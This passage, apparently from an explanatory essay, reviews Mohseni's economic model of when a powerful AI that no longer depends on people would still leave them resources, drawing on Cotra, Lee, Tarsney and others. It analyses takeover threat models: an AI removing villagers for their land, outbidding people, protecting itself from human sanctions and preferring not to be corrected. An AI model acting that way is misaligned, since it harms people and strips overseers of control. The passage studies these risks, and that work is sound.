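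Thompson and Mohseni disagree more deeply about whether human output will stay worth taking. Thompson assumes it will, because an AI might leave zinc-making to people for the same reason the master mason leaves plain walls to her apprentice. Mohseni replies that people must add more than the AI could produce with the resources they use. If human help accounted for 3% of an AI's output but people needed 10% of the resources, an AI that didn't care about them would do better to take the resources and lose the help.

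Once the AI has a better use for those resources, its patience no longer protects people. Suppose the AI collects 25 sacks a year in tax but could grow 60 on the villagers' land with its own machines. If it removed the villagers, it would lose 100 sacks this year and gain 35 a year from next year on. With a δ of 0.5, those gains are worth only 35 sacks to it now, so it lets the villagers stay. With a δ of 0.9, they are worth 315, so it removes them.

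Exit has a similar limit. Mohseni shows that AIs competing for people's cooperation would offer better terms, but none would offer more than that cooperation was worth to it. If every AI had an independence of 0.98 and nothing to fear from people, the winner would leave people at most 2% of the resources, however many others were bidding. The same limit would apply if people threatened to stop producing instead of leaving. Three of Thompson's four restraints therefore work only while AIs want what people make. The other, credible sanctions, corresponds to Mohseni's cost of conflict.

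### Will AI stop needing people?

Mohseni assumes that an AI's independence rises with its capability. Complete independence would match what Cotra, who studies AI risk at the evaluation group METR, calls a self-sufficient AI population. If every human died suddenly, such AIs could keep their power stations and chip factories running and continue making copies of themselves. In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population would more likely than not exist within ten years.

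In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance that AI will no longer need humans within 20 years at less than 10%. He argues that robots still have poor hands and break down too often, and that much of the knowledge in a chip factory is only in its workers' heads. His middle estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra answers that companies have strong reasons to automate chip-making, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn missing skills by trial and error. She guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them.

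Software development may stop depending on people much sooner than manufacturing and mining do. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that AI may soon be able to improve itself without people. An AI that designed its own successors would still need people if it couldn't mine the quartz for its chips without them.

Cotra also points out that AI self-sufficiency depends on what people build as well as on what AI can do. An AI able to run every power station by robot would still need people if nobody had given it the robots. Mohseni's assumption is therefore partly a prediction about human choices. Cotra expects competition to push companies to automate quickly, but if they held back, AI could keep depending on people well after it became capable of doing their work.

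The amount of work left to people is a poor measure of their leverage. Lee expects robots to do 95 to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest. If production stopped without that last 1%, the AI would still depend almost wholly on people. But if it needed only a few thousand people, it could choose the most willing or the easiest to coerce, as Cotra warns, and everyone else would gain nothing from its dependence.

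### Will people's power to do damage keep up?

The assumption that the relative cost of conflict falls is intuitive but harder to establish. It holds if people can destroy a fixed amount while the AI's output grows, but not if the amount they can destroy grows as fast as the AI does. For example, people able to shut down half of all data centres would impose the same relative cost whether there were ten or 10,000, provided the AI still ran on them.

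An AI would have good reason to spread out its equipment, build spares and protect them. It might find ways to disable whatever people planned to use against it. People could respond by keeping control of something it could not quickly replace, such as its power supply. Mohseni recommends preserving the ability to impose costs, because people would have no other leverage over an AI that did not care about them and no longer depended on them.

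### Are an AI's goals insatiable?

Mohseni's claim that care must become nearly perfect also depends on the assumption that, as the AI grows more capable, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI grows without limit relative to its value to people. This would not be true of an AI that wanted only one fleet of ships.

Many researchers argue that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power and resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in this claim, but says it is less useful for prediction than its supporters hoped. Often none of an agent's options gives it clearly more power than the others, so we can't predict what it will do just from knowing that power is useful. The claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the situation that concerns Mohseni.

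But an agent can want power without wanting unlimited resources. Tarsney's agents rank a finite number of possible outcomes, so there is a best one, and they gain nothing from having more than they need to reach it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. Many open-ended goals are better served by a large amount of power than a moderate amount, but an AI with a closed-ended goal may have little use for so much.

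Mohseni tested how much depends on this by solving his model for 16,384 combinations of values. When the AI's appetite grew with its capability, 42% of the combinations required an α of at least 0.9, compared with none when its appetite did not grow. His result about leverage was unaffected, since an uncaring AI gives people a good deal under exactly the same conditions either way. If the AI's appetite were limited, people who had lost their leverage would still need it to care about them, but not almost exclusively.

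A modest goal may not be enough if people value being able to correct an AI as well as their material comfort. An AI with such a goal could easily feed and house everyone, as Barnett argues, but it would still prefer that nobody interfered with the goal. Mohseni shows that the AI must care about people to some degree before it will accept correction, and must care more if correction works well.

### Growth, distance and law

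AI might make the economy so large that people need only a tiny part of it. Mohseni accepts that growth would make supporting them a smaller burden, but this helps only if the AI cares about them. If its output rose from 100 to 1,000 units while the share people needed fell from 10% to 1%, it would still give up only 10 units to support them, and the required α would stay at about 0.94. This pattern can't continue indefinitely if people always need some minimum of land, food and energy.

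An AI that needed nothing from people might also go elsewhere and leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that they would then keep what they had before AI. They would be in danger only if the AI wanted something they were using. It could get this without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy until they could no longer afford enough.

Mohseni cites the economist Robin Hanson, who, like Barnett, thinks people could live on what they own if AIs accepted the same law as people. Mohseni asks what would enforce that law once people had no leverage. Another AI might, but people would then depend on how much that AI cared about them. A constraint within the AI itself might also work, but he regards that as a form of alignment. If AIs remain tools without goals of their own, people face the same problem with whoever controls them.
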